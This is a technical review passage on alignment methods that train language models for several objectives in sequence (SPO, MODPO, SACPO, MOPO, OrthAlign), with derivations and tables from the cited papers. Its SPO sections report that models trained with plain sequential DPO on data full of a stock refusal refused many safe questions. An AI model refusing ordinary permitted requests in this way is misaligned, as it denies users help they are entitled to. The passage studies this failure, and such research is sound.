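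After four rounds at α = 0.1, the objectives have weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, in the order of training. The ideal SPO model is therefore optimal for a weighted sum of the objectives, as the ideal MODPO model is, and α and the order of the rounds determine the weights.

Since α is never negative, no objective can get more weight than an earlier one. A developer who wants the last objective to count most has to train it earlier or use a smaller β in its round. Large differences in weight require a large α. With two objectives, a balance of 3 to 1 needs α = 2.

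The weights add up to 4.6 instead of 1, which affects how far the model can move from its starting point, π₀. Dividing by 4.6 gives shares of about 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, and an effective β of about 0.022 instead of 0.1. Each round's KL penalty applies only to the distance from the previous model, and nothing in the loss limits the total distance from π₀.

At α = 0, the formula describes plain sequential DPO and gives every objective a weight of exactly 1. An ideally trained model would then forget nothing, because the KL penalty in round two keeps it close to π₁, which already contains the first reward. If plain sequential DPO loses most of a model's helpfulness in practice, real training must end up far from this optimum. For the earlier example of a response that is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless than the alternative, the combined gap is −1.0 with plain sequential DPO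 and −0.8 with SPO at α = 0.1 and helpfulness first.

### From a threshold to a fixed coefficient

The thresholds Hᵢ do not appear in the SPO loss. In the constrained problem, α should take whatever value brings the average of R₁ up to its threshold, but in Lou and colleagues' algorithm, the developer chooses α before training and keeps it fixed throughout the round. Any given α is correct for some threshold, but the developer can find out which one only by measuring the finished model. If the first reward falls too low during training, α does not adjust, so SPO penalises drops in the earlier reward but does not guarantee that it stays above any minimum.

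In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Lou and colleagues propose a remedy, which they develop in an appendix. It solves the dual problem, which means optimising the multiplier as well as the model, and adjusts α during training to keep the earlier rewards near a chosen threshold. The usual rule for such an adjustment is

new α = max(0, α + η · (H₁ − current average of R₁))

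where η is a small step size. When the first reward is below its floor, α rises and the protection becomes stronger. When the reward is above the floor, α falls, which leaves the model freer to learn the new objective.

An update of this kind needs an estimate of the first reward on responses that the current model generates, so it loses some of DPO's simplicity. The implicit reward of π₁ could provide the estimate. This reward omits a term that depends only on the prompt, but the term cancels if the threshold is set relative to the average reward π₁ achieved on the same prompts. The main experiments used a fixed α of 0.1, so they do not test whether adjusting α would keep the first reward above a threshold.

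### The altered safety data

For the experiments with two objectives, Lou and colleagues started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Alpaca's example answers. They then trained with LoRA adapters for two epochs (passes through the data) per objective, with β at 0.1. They used the 26,878 preference pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, an early release of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

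For the main tests, they changed these data to make the objectives harder to combine. In every pair with one harmful and one harmless response, they replaced the harmless response with the same sentence: "Sorry, but as an AI assistant, I cannot provide any information on this." They labelled this refusal as more harmless and the harmful response as more helpful. This affected 19.0% of the pairs, or about 5,100.

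The change removes the best answers to risky questions, those that withhold dangerous details but still offer useful advice. In the altered data, every pair with one safe and one unsafe response consists of a harmful answer and the same unhelpful sentence. The set is therefore a demanding test of whether a model can avoid learning to refuse, but it is weaker evidence of how often sequential training would cause the problem with ordinary data.

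Lou and colleagues trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second because the altered data can make a model overfit to harmlessness and lose variety in its language. They did not report results for the reverse order on the same data, so the results do not show how much of SPO's advantage depends on the order.

### How the judge scored the answers

GPT-4 Turbo scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 on understanding of the user's intent, helpfulness, quality of language and safety. For the helpfulness test sets, an answer's score was the average of all the criteria except safety. For the harmlessness sets, it was the average of all except helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo scored each pair twice, once in each order, and ties counted as half a win.

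Two thirds of the harmlessness score therefore comes from understanding and language. A curt refusal may get full marks for safety and still score lower overall than a longer answer that is slightly less safe, so a higher harmlessness score does not necessarily mean a model is safer.

Lou and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by having people rank 1,450 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with the human rankings on 99.5% of the safety comparisons but only 63.7% of the helpfulness comparisons. Random errors would pull win rates towards 50%, so they could not produce a large lead for SPO. A systematic bias could, such as a stronger preference for longer answers than people have. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to ignore length, but that may not have prevented such a bias.

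### SPO against single-objective and plain sequential DPO

The table gives the share of questions on which SPO's answer won. The first two test sets measure helpfulness, and the last two measure harmlessness.

| Opponent | Size | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 7B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 13B | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
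| DPO on helpfulness only | 7B | 47.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 13B | 47.2% | 44.1% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 7B | 64.6% | 68.6% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 13B | 64.0% | 66.3% | 51.8% | 51.0% |

At 7B parameters, SPO was somewhat less harmless than plain sequential DPO but much more helpful. It was nearly as helpful as the model trained on helpfulness alone, so the second round of training left most of the first round's effect intact.

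At 13B, SPO won on all four test sets. Lou and colleagues report that the larger plain sequential model overfitted to harmlessness and always gave extremely simple, harmless answers. Because of how the judge computed its scores, SPO's lead on the harmlessness sets probably reflects better language and understanding more than greater safety.

On helpfulness, SPO beat plain sequential DPO by a much wider margin than it beat DPO on harmlessness alone, at both model sizes. Win rates against a common opponent are only an indirect comparison, but these suggest that training on helpfulness first left the model less helpful than skipping that round. Forgetting alone doesn't fully explain this, because if the harmlessness round had merely erased the helpfulness training, the two DPO models should have been about equally helpful.

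SPO also beat two reinforcement learning methods that use separate reward models. With 7B-parameter models, it won 65% to 81% of comparisons on helpfulness and 56% to 58% on harmlessness. Both of those methods ran with default settings, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

DPO on mixed labels, another baseline, also lost, but its labels prioritized harmlessness and were random when both responses were harmless, which discarded most of the information about helpfulness. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about DPO with a sensible overall label. The two-objective tests also left out MODPO and DPO loss weighting, which would have been closer comparisons.

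Lou and colleagues compared SPO with DPO soups, which merges the helpfulness and harmlessness models, and SPO won on 79.0% of AlpacaEval questions but only 41.2% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF. They think the harmlessness model dominated the merged model because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers.

### Refusals and the choice of α

One experiment measured over-refusal by training a 7B model on helpfulness for two epochs and then on harmlessness for five. After each harmlessness epoch, the model received 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval, and its refusals were counted using keywords and a manual check.

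| Epoch of harmlessness training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |

Under plain sequential DPO, most of the loss of earlier alignment happened in the first epoch, so stopping early would not have prevented it. SPO's result is striking, although zero refusals in 200 questions is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5%.

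Lou and colleagues also varied α in the second round. Here they measured performance with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, one of the reinforcement learning baselines, instead of GPT-4. Higher is better on both scores, and the second column gives the weights implied by the formula above.

| α | Implied weights (helpfulness : harmlessness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
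| 0 | 1.00 : 1 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 : 1 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 : 1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 : 1 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 : 1 | 7.05 | −0.74 |
| 0.7 | 1.70 : 1 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

As α rises, helpfulness steadily increases and harmlessness steadily falls, so α does control the balance between them. Almost all of the helpfulness gain comes from raising α from 0 to 0.05, which adds 5.1 points and lowers harmlessness by 1.0. Raising α further to 0.7 adds only 0.6 points of helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by another 2.7. On these data, there is little reason to choose an α much above 0.1.

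The implied weights don't predict this jump, since a 5% change in the balance should have only a small effect. The altered pairs may explain it. On about 5,100 of them, the same sentence loses every helpfulness comparison and wins every harmlessness comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward, so neither round has a finite target for these pairs. The model keeps moving as long as training continues, and in plain sequential DPO the move towards refusal comes last.

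The same repetition would make SPO's offset unusually large. After a full round as the rejected response, the refusal sentence should be extremely improbable under π₁, making d₁ strongly negative on the pairs that teach refusal. If d₁ were −200, the gradient at the start of the second round would be 0.12β with α at 0.1, compared with 0.5β in plain sequential DPO. A small α could then block most of the learning on those pairs. Measuring d₁ on the altered pairs would test this explanation. If it is right, SPO should make less difference on data without a stock refusal.

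### The original data, in the opposite order

Lou and colleagues also trained a 7B model on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. SPO beat plain sequential DPO on 76.9% and 76.2% of questions in the two harmlessness sets, and on 53.1% and 56.3% in the two helpfulness sets.

SPO again protected the objective trained first. This time, the risk was that training for helpfulness would make the model willing to give harmful answers, which is arguably worse than refusing safe questions. SPO also did slightly better on the second objective, so protecting the first did it no visible harm on these data. That is encouraging because the labels came from the dataset, not from a rule designed to create conflict. But both the order and the data changed between the two experiments, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each change.

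The same SPO model won 51% to 56% of comparisons with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, across the four test sets. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has a stronger base model, it was roughly level on three sets and won 60.4% on the fourth. All of these are small models from 2023, and Lou and colleagues name the lack of very large models as their main limitation.

### Four objectives

A synthetic test with four objectives measured forgetting more directly. Lou and colleagues took 10,000 samples from the safety data and defined each objective as the presence of a special token in a different part of the response: at the beginning, somewhere in the first half, somewhere in the second half, or at the end. In the pairs for a given objective, the preferred response always contained that objective's token, and the other three appeared with a probability of 10%. A perfect model would include all four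 tokens in every response.

After one epoch on each objective, the models produced the tokens at these rates:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The objectives in this test don't conflict, since a response can contain all four tokens. Plain sequential DPO still lost nearly everything except the last objective, so a model can forget an earlier objective even when the new one is compatible with it. With SPO, the model did best on the oldest objective, which fits the implied weights, but the order of the other three doesn't match them.

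As with the fixed refusal, the labels here are perfectly consistent, so the reward gaps are unbounded and the last round can push the model very far. Human labels are noisier, so the collapse might be milder with them.

MODPO also scored 0% for responses with all four tokens. Lou and colleagues attribute this to how little data satisfied all four objectives. If the tokens were inserted independently, only about one preferred response in a thousand would contain all four. SPO had an advantage on such data because it trained on each objective's own pairs, which always differed in the relevant token. MODPO learns about the objectives in its margin only from pairs that happen to differ on them, which would be about 18% of pairs for each of the other tokens if insertion were independent. The result shows a weakness of MODPO when each dataset contains little variation on the other objectives, but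 it does not show how the two methods would compare on ordinary responses.

The test on HelpSteer2 is more realistic. Lou and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order, using 10,100 pairs. The table shows how often SPO won on each attribute.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 57.3% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 49.4% |
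| DPO soups | 66.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 53.3% |

As expected, SPO beats plain sequential DPO on the three earlier attributes and matches it on the last, but its lead is much smaller than on the altered safety data. This may be partly because helpfulness and correctness are almost the same objective in this dataset, so training on the second mostly reinforces the first. For a developer with ordinary attribute labels, a win rate of 55% to 58% is probably a better estimate of SPO's benefit than the 80% from the altered data.

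### When plain sequential DPO forgets

How much protection is worth adding depends on how much earlier alignment a model would lose without it. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines plain sequential DPO across several preference settings and finds that a second round can partly degrade the first objective, leave it stable or improve it, depending on the objectives, their order and the strength of the training signal. In some settings, some preference pairs improve and others worsen while the average hardly changes, so the average can hide losses on some prompts.

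To find the cause, the same study compared the second round's gradients with those of the first objective. They were nearly orthogonal in every setting, so the second round pushed the model's parameters neither towards the first objective nor directly against it. This gives little support to the idea that forgetting comes mainly from conflict between the objectives, and it is consistent with the four-token test, where forgetting occurred without any conflict. If forgetting comes from general drift in the parameters instead, SPO's offset may do little to prevent it, because the offset changes how strongly the model learns from each pair according to whether the objectives agree on it.

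These findings are compatible with the refusals that Lou and colleagues observed, because the two studies measured different things. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* scored fixed pairs of responses by the log-probabilities the model assigned to them, without having the model write anything. A model can still assign a higher probability to the more helpful of two given answers and yet begin its own answer with an apology that appears in neither.

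## Other constraints that protect an objective

SPO protects earlier objectives through an offset in the loss of each later round. Other methods protect objectives through the order of training, minimum values for objectives that are not being optimized, or the model's parameters.

### Training for helpfulness, then for safety

SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization) trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, with no extra term in either loss. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from this problem:

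maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: average g(x, y) ≥ b

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, g is the reward for safety, and b is the lowest acceptable average safety. If λ* is the correct Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, the solution is the model that RLHF would produce with the reward r + λ*g. DPO's exact solution therefore applies, and because the exponential of a sum is a product, it splits into two factors:

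π*(y | x) ∝ [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)] · exp(λ* · g(x, y) / β)

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the part in square brackets is π_r, the best model for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore reach the constrained optimum by taking π_r as the reference model and training for safety, with β/λ* in place of β. This is Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues. If the second stage uses DPO, its loss on a safety pair is

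L = −log σ( (β/λ) · d )

where d is measured against π_r. This is plain sequential DPO with its own β in the second round. Take the earlier pair, in which one response is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless, and let β be 0.1 and λ be 0.5. The first stage has a target d of 20 and the second a target of −15. They add up to 5, which is also the target for a single run on r + 0.5g. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the stages can in theory come in either order.

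Theorem 1 requires exact training and the correct λ*. Two further theorems cover the case in which the rewards are estimates from data and the multiplier is a guess, λ̂. They make three assumptions:

- Some model exceeds the safety threshold by a margin ξ. This is the Slater condition, and it is usually easy to meet, because a model can refuse anything risky.
- Both rewards are linear functions of a shared set of features, with a size of at most B.
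- The finished model is exactly optimal for the estimated rewards.

Let e_r and e_g be limits on the errors in the two estimates for a given response. They hold with high probability and are larger for responses unlike those in the data. Define

E = e_r + λ* · e_g + |λ* − λ̂| · B

If the finished model meets the safety threshold b under the estimated safety reward, its true average safety falls short of b by at most the average of e_g · exp(2E/β) over the ideal model's responses. This bound goes to zero as the safety estimates become exact, but it grows exponentially with E. At β = 0.1, an E of 0.1 multiplies e_g by about 7, and an E of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. The theorem is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for calculating a safety margin.

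The limit on the loss of KL-penalised reward is looser:

−λ*b + average of (e_r + λ̂B) · exp(2E/β) + β · log(average of exp(E/β))

With perfect estimates and the correct multiplier, this equals λ*(B − b), although the true loss would be zero.

Neither theorem provides λ*. Safe RLHF, the reinforcement learning method that SACPO was meant to improve on, adjusts the multiplier during training. Wachi and colleagues avoid this because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and repeated training is expensive. They train at several values of β/λ and compare the results. In a variant called P-SACPO, they train once with a deliberately large λ, then average the resulting model's parameters with those of π_r. In both cases, as with SPO, the developer has to measure the finished model to check whether it meets the threshold.

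Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared its answers with those the model gave before this training, using 129 ordinary questions for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for safety. Applying DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety made the model much safer, with a slight loss of helpfulness, and beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The first stage worked equally well in principle with KTO, which needs each response marked good or bad rather than pairs of responses. KTO did significantly worse in the second stage, and they could not explain why. With 83 safety questions, the win rate has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points, so small differences between variants mean little.

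SACPO reduced helpfulness only slightly, whereas Lou and colleagues found that plain sequential DPO led a model to refuse most safe questions. SACPO's second stage uses the same form of loss function, but its safety pairs did not contain thousands of copies of one stock refusal. This supports the idea that Lou and colleagues' altered data caused much of the collapse, though the base models and settings also differed.

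Reversing the order gave broadly similar results, except for a noticeable gap when the second stage used a β/λ of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from limits in what the model can represent or from imperfect optimisation. The choice of β may also explain part of it, because β was 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. According to the theorem, with β/λ = 0.01, training for helpfulness first leads to the optimum for r/0.1 + g/0.01, while training for safety first leads to the optimum for r/0.01 + g/0.01, which gives helpfulness ten times as much weight.

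P-SACPO also did better than DPO soups, which averages separate helpfulness and safety models. Training the safety model from the helpful one seems to make the two easier to merge.

### Setting minimum win rates

MOPO, whose name differs from MODPO's by one letter, lets the developer choose a main objective and set a minimum for each of the others. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, express these minimums as win rates, so they need no reward models:

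maximise: average p(y preferred to y′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: average q_k(y preferred to y′) ≥ b_k, for every other objective k

The response y comes from the model being trained, and y′ comes from the model that produced the dataset. The probability that a labeller prefers y is p on the main objective and q_k on objective k, and τ corresponds to β. A threshold of 0.6 for harmlessness means the trained model must win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons. Measuring every objective in win rates avoids MODPO's problem of reward models with different scales.

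With a multiplier λ_k for each constraint, the best model satisfies

π(y) / π_ref(y) ∝ exp( [p(y) + Σ λ_k · q_k(y)] / τ )

where p(y) and q_k(y) are the response's average win rates. For fixed multipliers, then, MOPO also maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the main objective. The difference is that the developer sets the thresholds and the algorithm finds the weights. Like the adjustable α that Lou and colleagues proposed for SPO, λ_k rises while the estimated win rate on objective k is below b_k and falls once it is above, but MOPO needs no new responses during training. It estimates the current win rates from the dataset, counting each response in proportion to π(y)/π_ref(y). The model then trains to imitate the dataset's responses, weighted by the same ratio.

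Estimates from a finite dataset contain errors, and an estimate that is too high would hide a violated constraint. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, the lowest win rate under any reweighting of the data within a KL divergence of ε from the original. A larger ε makes the estimate more cautious. The exponent in the practical algorithm's formula has the opposite sign from the exponent in the derivation, which would make the estimate optimistic. This is probably a misprint, but if the code matches it, the constraint is weaker than intended.

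The practical algorithm also does not use fixed thresholds. Since developers rarely know which values are attainable, Agnihotri and colleagues periodically reset each threshold to a fraction of the win rate that a recent version of the model achieved. This prevents sudden losses but not gradual ones: if the fraction is 0.9 and the win rate falls to the threshold each time, a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.54 and then 0.49. They prove that sufficiently high thresholds lead to a Pareto-optimal model, but they call the condition overly conservative, and checking it requires points on the Pareto front that are unknown in practice. They leave a rigorous analysis of the algorithm to future work.

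### A benchmark with a known Pareto front

To compare methods against a true front, Agnihotri and colleagues used a toy problem in which prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1. They tested two pairs of reward functions:

| Setting | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | e^x + √y − y | −sin x − y² |
| B | (x + y)² | log[(1 + x) / (1 + y)] |

In one experiment, networks were trained with DPO on labels for each objective alone, on only the pairs where both labels agreed, and on labels generated from a weighted sum of the rewards, which represents MODPO. All three versions missed large parts of the Pareto front. MOPO came close to the front, as did directly choosing the response with the highest first reward among those that met a minimum on the second.

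This is weaker evidence against MODPO than it appears. The weighted-sum labels have the same ideal solution as MODPO, but the test did not use MODPO's loss. The direct constrained solution also used the true reward functions, while the DPO networks learned from sampled labels.

Whether a weighted sum should work depends on the reward functions. In setting A, the two rewards conflict only for y between 0 and 0.25, and every response in that range maximizes the weighted sum for some weight. For example, y = 0.1 is best when the first reward has a weight of about 0.26. Training at many weights could therefore cover the whole front, and if it didn't, the cause would be the training or too few weights.

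In setting B, both rewards curve upwards in y, so the weighted sum is always highest at y = 0 or y = 1, and the front has a dent. As before, a model that chooses at random between these two responses does better than one that gives a response in the dent. At x = 0, the response y = 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41, while answering y = 1 a quarter of the time and y = 0 otherwise averages 0.25 and −0.17. The constraint therefore helps here mainly if the model has to give one fixed response to each prompt.

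Agnihotri and colleagues also compared MOPO with MODPO on language models, using public reward models to score the answers. With Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness on a normalised scale, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO. With an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, MOPO scored 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for MODPO. With the same Mistral model, PARM, which trains one reward model to follow any chosen weights, scored 0.48 for helpfulness, slightly higher than MOPO, and the same 0.47 for harmlessness.

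In a test with three objectives, MOPO again beat MODPO on all of them: 0.39 to 0.04 on helpfulness, 0.22 to −0.09 on humour, and 0.17 to 0.08 on harmlessness. But DPO trained only on the pairs where the labels agreed also beat MODPO on all three. A method that discards every pair with conflicting labels should not easily beat one designed to use them, so MODPO's settings may have been poor.

### Keeping updates apart in the parameters

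SACPO and MOPO control what the model optimises, and in principle a later update may change any trained parameter. OrthAlign restricts the update itself. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, use LoRA adapters and proceed as follows:

1. Train the model for the first objective, such as harmlessness, and take the change ΔW that this made to each weight matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The directions with large singular values contain most of what the model learned about harmlessness.
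3. Decide how many of the remaining directions the next objective may use. A search raises the singular values of k weak directions to the average of the strong ones, as if the next objective had used them, and measures how far the harmlessness reward changes. It keeps the largest k for which the change stays within a set tolerance.
4. Train for the next objective, projecting each update onto the permitted directions. If the columns of Û are these directions, the projection is P = ÛÛᵀ, and the permitted part of a gradient G is PG.

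OrthAlign also caps the spectral norm of each update, which is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. If the cap is c, T updates can raise the spectral norm of a weight matrix by at most Tc, so the matrix's sensitivity to its input grows at most linearly with the number of updates.

Lin and colleagues' main guarantee uses a local approximation of the safety score and assumes that the score's gradient lies entirely within the protected directions. An update perpendicular to those directions then has no first-order effect on safety, and its second-order effect is at most ½ · κ · ‖Δθ‖², where Δθ is the update and κ is the largest curvature outside the protected directions.

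As stated, though, the theorem assumes that this curvature is positive. Under that assumption, the update cannot reduce safety, and the formula limits only how much safety improves. Near a maximum of the safety score, where safety training should end, the curvature is negative. The same algebra then limits the loss of safety, which is the guarantee a developer needs. This guarantee still applies only to small updates, and the algorithm takes its protected directions from ΔW rather than from the curvature in the theorem. Updates that are perpendicular within one matrix can also interact in later layers.

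The experiments trained Llama 3 and Mistral 7B models for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order. The harmlessness score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted. Helpfulness is a win rate on AlpacaEval, and truthfulness is a score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. These are the results for Llama 3, with helpfulness and truthfulness data from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2:

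| Method | Harmless (UltraFeedback) | Helpful | Truthful | Harmless (HelpSteer2) | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO baseline | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| MODPO | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| SPO | 58.4 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 62.0 |
| DPO soups | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 61.2 | 58.9 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |

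OrthAlign outperforms MODPO and SPO mostly on harmlessness, where it leads by 20 to 31 points. The three methods are within about a point of one another on helpfulness.

The comparison tests only one setting of each competing method. MODPO ran with equal weights. In the two-objective test with Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, it was the most helpful model, at 79.0% against OrthAlign's 69.9%, but far less harmless, at 49.5% against 88.1%. A different weight might have traded some of that helpfulness for harmlessness. Lin and colleagues also list equal weights as SPO's setting, but the published SPO loss uses α instead, so their version may differ from the original.

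Adding the projection to other methods gives better evidence that it works. With HelpSteer2 and two objectives, it had these effects:

| Method | Harmless without projection | Harmless with projection | Helpful without projection | Helpful with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 93.8 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| MODPO | 48.5 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| SPO | 71.2 | 92.9 | 61.2 | 67.3 |

Both scores improved for every method. With the projection, DPO and SPO performed about equally well, so SPO's protecting term added little.

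The reason the projection works is less clear. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to removing conflict between gradients, but *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that the gradients of successive objectives were already nearly orthogonal. The projection also limits the directions in which the second round can change the model, and this alone might reduce forgetting. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

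OrthAlign also protected harmlessness better than helpfulness. DPO on harmlessness alone reached 90.4% on harmlessness, and OrthAlign still had 88.1% after training for helpfulness. In the opposite order, DPO on helpfulness alone reached 77.2% on helpfulness, but OrthAlign fell to 61.9% after training for harmlessness. The two orders had similar average scores, so the averages don't show this 15-point loss.

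### What a constraint costs

A constraint protects one objective by limiting what the model can learn about another, so a threshold that is too strict can stop the model from learning the new objective. Lin and colleagues warn that in OrthAlign, a small tolerance leaves few directions for the next round. On their data, however, a fairly tight limit reduced helpfulness very little. As they raised the number of permitted directions from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness hardly changed from 14 directions onwards.

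In MOPO, if no model can meet a fixed set of thresholds, at least one multiplier keeps rising and the main objective has less and less influence. In SACPO's theory, the correct multiplier is at most the reward lost by moving from the constrained optimum to some safer model, divided by ξ, the margin by which that model exceeds the threshold. As the threshold approaches the highest attainable safety, beyond which no model can meet it, ξ approaches zero and this limit grows without bound. Wachi and colleagues' most conservative model for P-SACPO had a β of 0.1 and a β/λ of 0.01, so λ was 10. At that value, a safety advantage of just over 0.2 points outweighs a helpfulness advantage of 2 points.

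SPO, SACPO and MOPO all constrain averages, so a model that meets a constraint may still not provide the protection a developer wants. Suppose the average safety score must be at least 0, and a model scores 1 on 990 prompts and −50 on the other 10. Its average is 0.49, so it passes despite ten very harmful answers. Similarly, in MOPO's length experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues set a minimum and maximum response length. The mean length stayed within the range in every case, but individual responses could still fall outside it.

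Defining g as 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one would limit the share of unsafe answers, so many good scores could not offset one extreme score. It would still not determine which prompts receive the unsafe answers. Protecting every prompt would require a separate constraint and multiplier for each, but a preference dataset usually has only a few responses per prompt from which to estimate the multiplier.

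## What the margin and the constraint do to a single training pair

Constraints on averages describe what a finished model should achieve, but training works through one pair at a time. For each pair, MODPO's margin and SPO's offset are fixed numbers inside the sigmoid. They change how strongly the pair counts in training, but not which response is preferred.

### The two gradients

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the model's parameters is

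∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βd) · [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A training step along the bracket makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a factor between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. Lou and colleagues publish the corresponding gradient for SPO. Zhou and colleagues do not write one out for MODPO, but it follows from their loss by the chain rule. With the same bracket in each case, the two are

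∇L_MODPO = −(β/w) · σ( [(1 − w) · m − βd] / w ) · [ … ]

∇L_SPO = −β · σ(αβd₁ − βd₂) · [ … ]

Both methods therefore reweight pairs by multiplying the DPO direction by a positive number, which is larger when the preferred response is also better on the other objective and smaller when it is worse.

At the start of training, the log-ratio gap of the model in training is 0. In one example pair, the preferred response is 2 points better on the other objective, and in a second pair it is 2 points worse. For SPO, these gaps are measured by the first model's implicit reward, so βd₁ is +2 or −2.

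| Loss | Factor when the objectives agree (+2) | Factor when they conflict (−2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| SPO, α = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| MODPO, w = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| MODPO, w = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.000000015 | 66 million |

When β is 0.1, the multiplier in front of the factor is 0.1 for DPO and SPO, 0.2 for MODPO at w = 0.5, and 1 for MODPO at w = 0.1. Each multiplier applies equally to every pair, so it does not affect the balance between pairs.

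At w = 0.1 the conflict pair has practically no effect, as if it had been filtered out of the dataset. If the pairs are labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness supplies the margin, a model meant to prioritize harmlessness starts out learning almost entirely from pairs in which the more harmless response was also the more helpful one. The other pairs contain just as much information about harmlessness, but the loss doesn't use it directly.

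### How the factor changes during training

A filtered pair can affect training again if d falls far enough. MODPO's factor equals 0.5 when βd = (1 − w) · m, which for the conflict pair means d = −10 at w = 0.5 and d = −18 at w = 0.1. If training on other pairs pushes d that low, the conflict pair's gradient starts to counteract the decrease. Deleting the pair would also remove this effect.

The weight also determines how abruptly a pair switches on or off. In DPO with β at 0.1, the factor falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as d rises by 40. In MODPO the same fall takes 20 units at w = 0.5 and only 4 at w = 0.1. For small w the loss on a pair is close to

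max(0, (1 − w) · m − βd) / w

which is zero once d exceeds (1 − w) · m / β and rises in a straight line below that. At w = 0.1, the agreeing pair demands a d of at least about 18, and the conflict pair a d of at least about −18. Both are lower limits, and neither pair sets an upper one.

SPO's offset works the same way on a smaller scale. For the conflict pair with α and β at 0.1, d₁ is −20, and the SPO gradient at any d₂ equals the plain DPO gradient at d₂ + 2, as if training had already raised d₂ by 2. This shift is small if training then moves d₂ by 30 or more.

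### Two-round SPO as a case of MODPO

The table makes SPO look much weaker than MODPO, but the two losses are measured from different starting points. SPO's d₂ compares the model in training with π₁, the model from the first round, whereas MODPO compares it with the original reference model, π₀. Let D be the log-ratio gap of the model in training against π₀. Log ratios add, so D = d₁ + d₂, and the expression inside SPO's sigmoid becomes

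βd₂ − αβd₁ = β(D − d₁) − αβd₁ = βD − (1 + α) · βd₁

Now take MODPO on the second objective's pairs, and let the first model's implicit reward supply the margin, so that m = βd₁. Writing b for MODPO's own KL coefficient, its expression is

[bD − (1 − w) · βd₁] / w

The two losses are identical when w = 1/(2 + α) and b = β/(2 + α). The ratio of the first objective's weight to the second's is then 1 + α to 1. For example, two-round SPO with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1 is equivalent to MODPO with w ≈ 0.476 and b ≈ 0.048. Neither paper states this identity, but it follows from substituting these values into the published losses. It holds for every pair and every model, so it does not depend on ideal training.

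The construction is close to the one in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, where the margin also came from a DPO-trained model. But they write both stages with the same β, and the identity holds only if β is smaller in the second stage.

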